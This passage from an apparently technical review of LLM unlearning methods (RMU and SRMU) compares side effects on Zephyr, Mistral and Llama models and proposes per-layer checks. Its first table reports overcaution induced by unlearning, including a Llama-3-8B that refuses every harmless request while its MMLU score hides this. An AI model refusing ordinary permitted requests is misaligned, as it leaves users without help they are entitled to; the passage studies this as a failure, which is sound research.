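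The table shows what happened on prompts that have nothing to do with the forget set. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Negative film reviews labelled negative | Zephyr-7B | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
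| Harmless requests refused | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Naming a country's capital without being told the task | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |

The researchers present these side effects as a way to control the unlearned model, and warn that others could misuse this control. The side effects are also evidence of leakage, because the push could hardly change a film review's label unless some of it reached film reviews.

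The Llama-3-8B model that refused every harmless request still scored 62.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.8% originally. MMLU compares the model's scores for four answer letters, so it can't detect that a model refuses requests. The result fits the idea that a Wikitext retain set doesn't protect conversation. However, the researchers did not examine individual neurons, and even a small shift in the refusal direction might be enough to cause refusals.

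Later layers keep their original weights, so a direction that influenced truthfulness before unlearning still does so afterwards. In a test without any training, adding the truth direction to an original model's activations raised its TruthfulQA score. This did not produce selective forgetting, because WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. Training concentrates the shift in activations on forget text, but imperfectly.

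A random direction usually has no such meaning. A bound in the paper implies that, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with any given concept direction has at least a 98.8% probability of lying between −0.05 and 0.05. The bound assumes that all directions are equally likely, but RMU's vectors have only positive entries, so they could resemble a concept direction that also points partly toward the all-ones vector.

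Random directions can still do serious damage. After one Mistral-7B run that used a random direction, the model answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive film reviews it was asked to label, compared with none before unlearning. MMLU fell by 8.3 points in that run, which was a warning sign but understated the failure.

### Pushing only selected parts of the activation

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, try to reduce the damage by concentrating the push on entries of the activation that matter more for forget text than for retain text. Their method, SRMU, averages the activations on each set, giving **v**_f and **v**_r, and computes an importance for each entry:

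$$I = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program scales the importances so that the largest is 1. It then multiplies each entry's importance by a random sign, +1 or −1, and by a coefficient to get the target.

An entry that averages 0.9 on forget text and 0.1 on retain text has an importance of about 2.3. One that is equally active on both has an importance of about 0.7. If the first has the highest importance, the second still receives 30% of the full push, so the selection is only partial. The formula is also undefined when the ratio falls below −1, which can happen because activation entries can be negative. The code must handle this case, perhaps by using absolute values.

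Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain text:

| Retain text | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Wikitext | RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Wikitext | SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| same subject as forget set | RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| same subject as forget set | Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
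| same subject as forget set | SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU's gains over RMU are no larger than the differences between RMU runs in different studies. With the closer retain set, SRMU removes about 10 points more biology accuracy than RMU at a similar MMLU score, but it still loses 6 points of MMLU and leaves biology accuracy 13 points above chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that RMU's failure on closely related text is inherent to the method, because a wide search over the coefficient did not fix it. But they kept α at 1,200, which may have caused the failure. The same may be true of Dang and colleagues' sweep, which used a similar retain set. Chen and colleagues also report no scores for virology or any other neighbouring subject, so we don't know whether SRMU protects the knowledge it was designed to protect. Their experiments cover one model and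 do not compare target layers.

In one control experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the signs in the target vector. MMLU stayed at 57.1% with mixed signs, but fell to 28.8% when every sign was positive and to 24.8% when every sign was negative. All three targets have the same length for a given coefficient, so the target's direction may matter a great deal for unrelated text, even if forgetting depends mainly on the target's length. MMLU stayed at 56.7% when they replaced the signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, as RMU does. But this also shortens the target by roughly 40%, and they do not say whether they retuned the coefficient for each version.

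### Checks for each candidate layer

These checks apply to each layer that passes the usual WMDP and MMLU tests:

| Check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| MMLU scores by subject, especially virology, computer security and college biology | Loss of a neighbouring subject that the average hides |
| MMLU with a forget word in one wrong option, and again with an unrelated odd word | Forget words acting as triggers, as opposed to general fragility |
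| Component along **u** on neighbouring text, chat and code, compared with Wikitext | A push that leaks onto harmless text before it affects answers |
| Written replies to harmless requests, some about neighbouring subjects | Gibberish, refusals or changes in tone that letter scores miss |
| Prediction loss on code, dialogue and other languages | Damage to neurons that are silent on Wikitext |
| A second run with a different random target vector | Damage that depends on the direction of the target |

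A tester should run the same tests on the original model, since altered questions can be easier or harder than the ordinary ones. The component along **u** is the easiest measurement, because it requires running only the lower layers and no answers. The tester should also place the forget word in each of the four options in turn, because the word can disturb only the text that follows it.

Published layer sweeps omit most of these checks. On WMDP, Dang and colleagues reported only scores on the two hazardous subjects and overall MMLU for each layer. Dosajh and Sanghi's task score and Wang and colleagues' comparison of fictional authors measured knowledge close to the forget set, but only for documents or people introduced in fine-tuning. No published sweep appears to have run the forget-word test, checked written replies to harmless requests or measured the push on neighbouring text at more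 than one target layer.

This gap could change how the layers rank. In Dang and colleagues' sweeps, Llama-3-8B looked safest of the three models, losing at most 2.4 points of MMLU accuracy at any layer. Yet in the later forget-word test, with RMU at layer 7, its accuracy was 25.9 points lower when the options included a forget word than on the ordinary questions.
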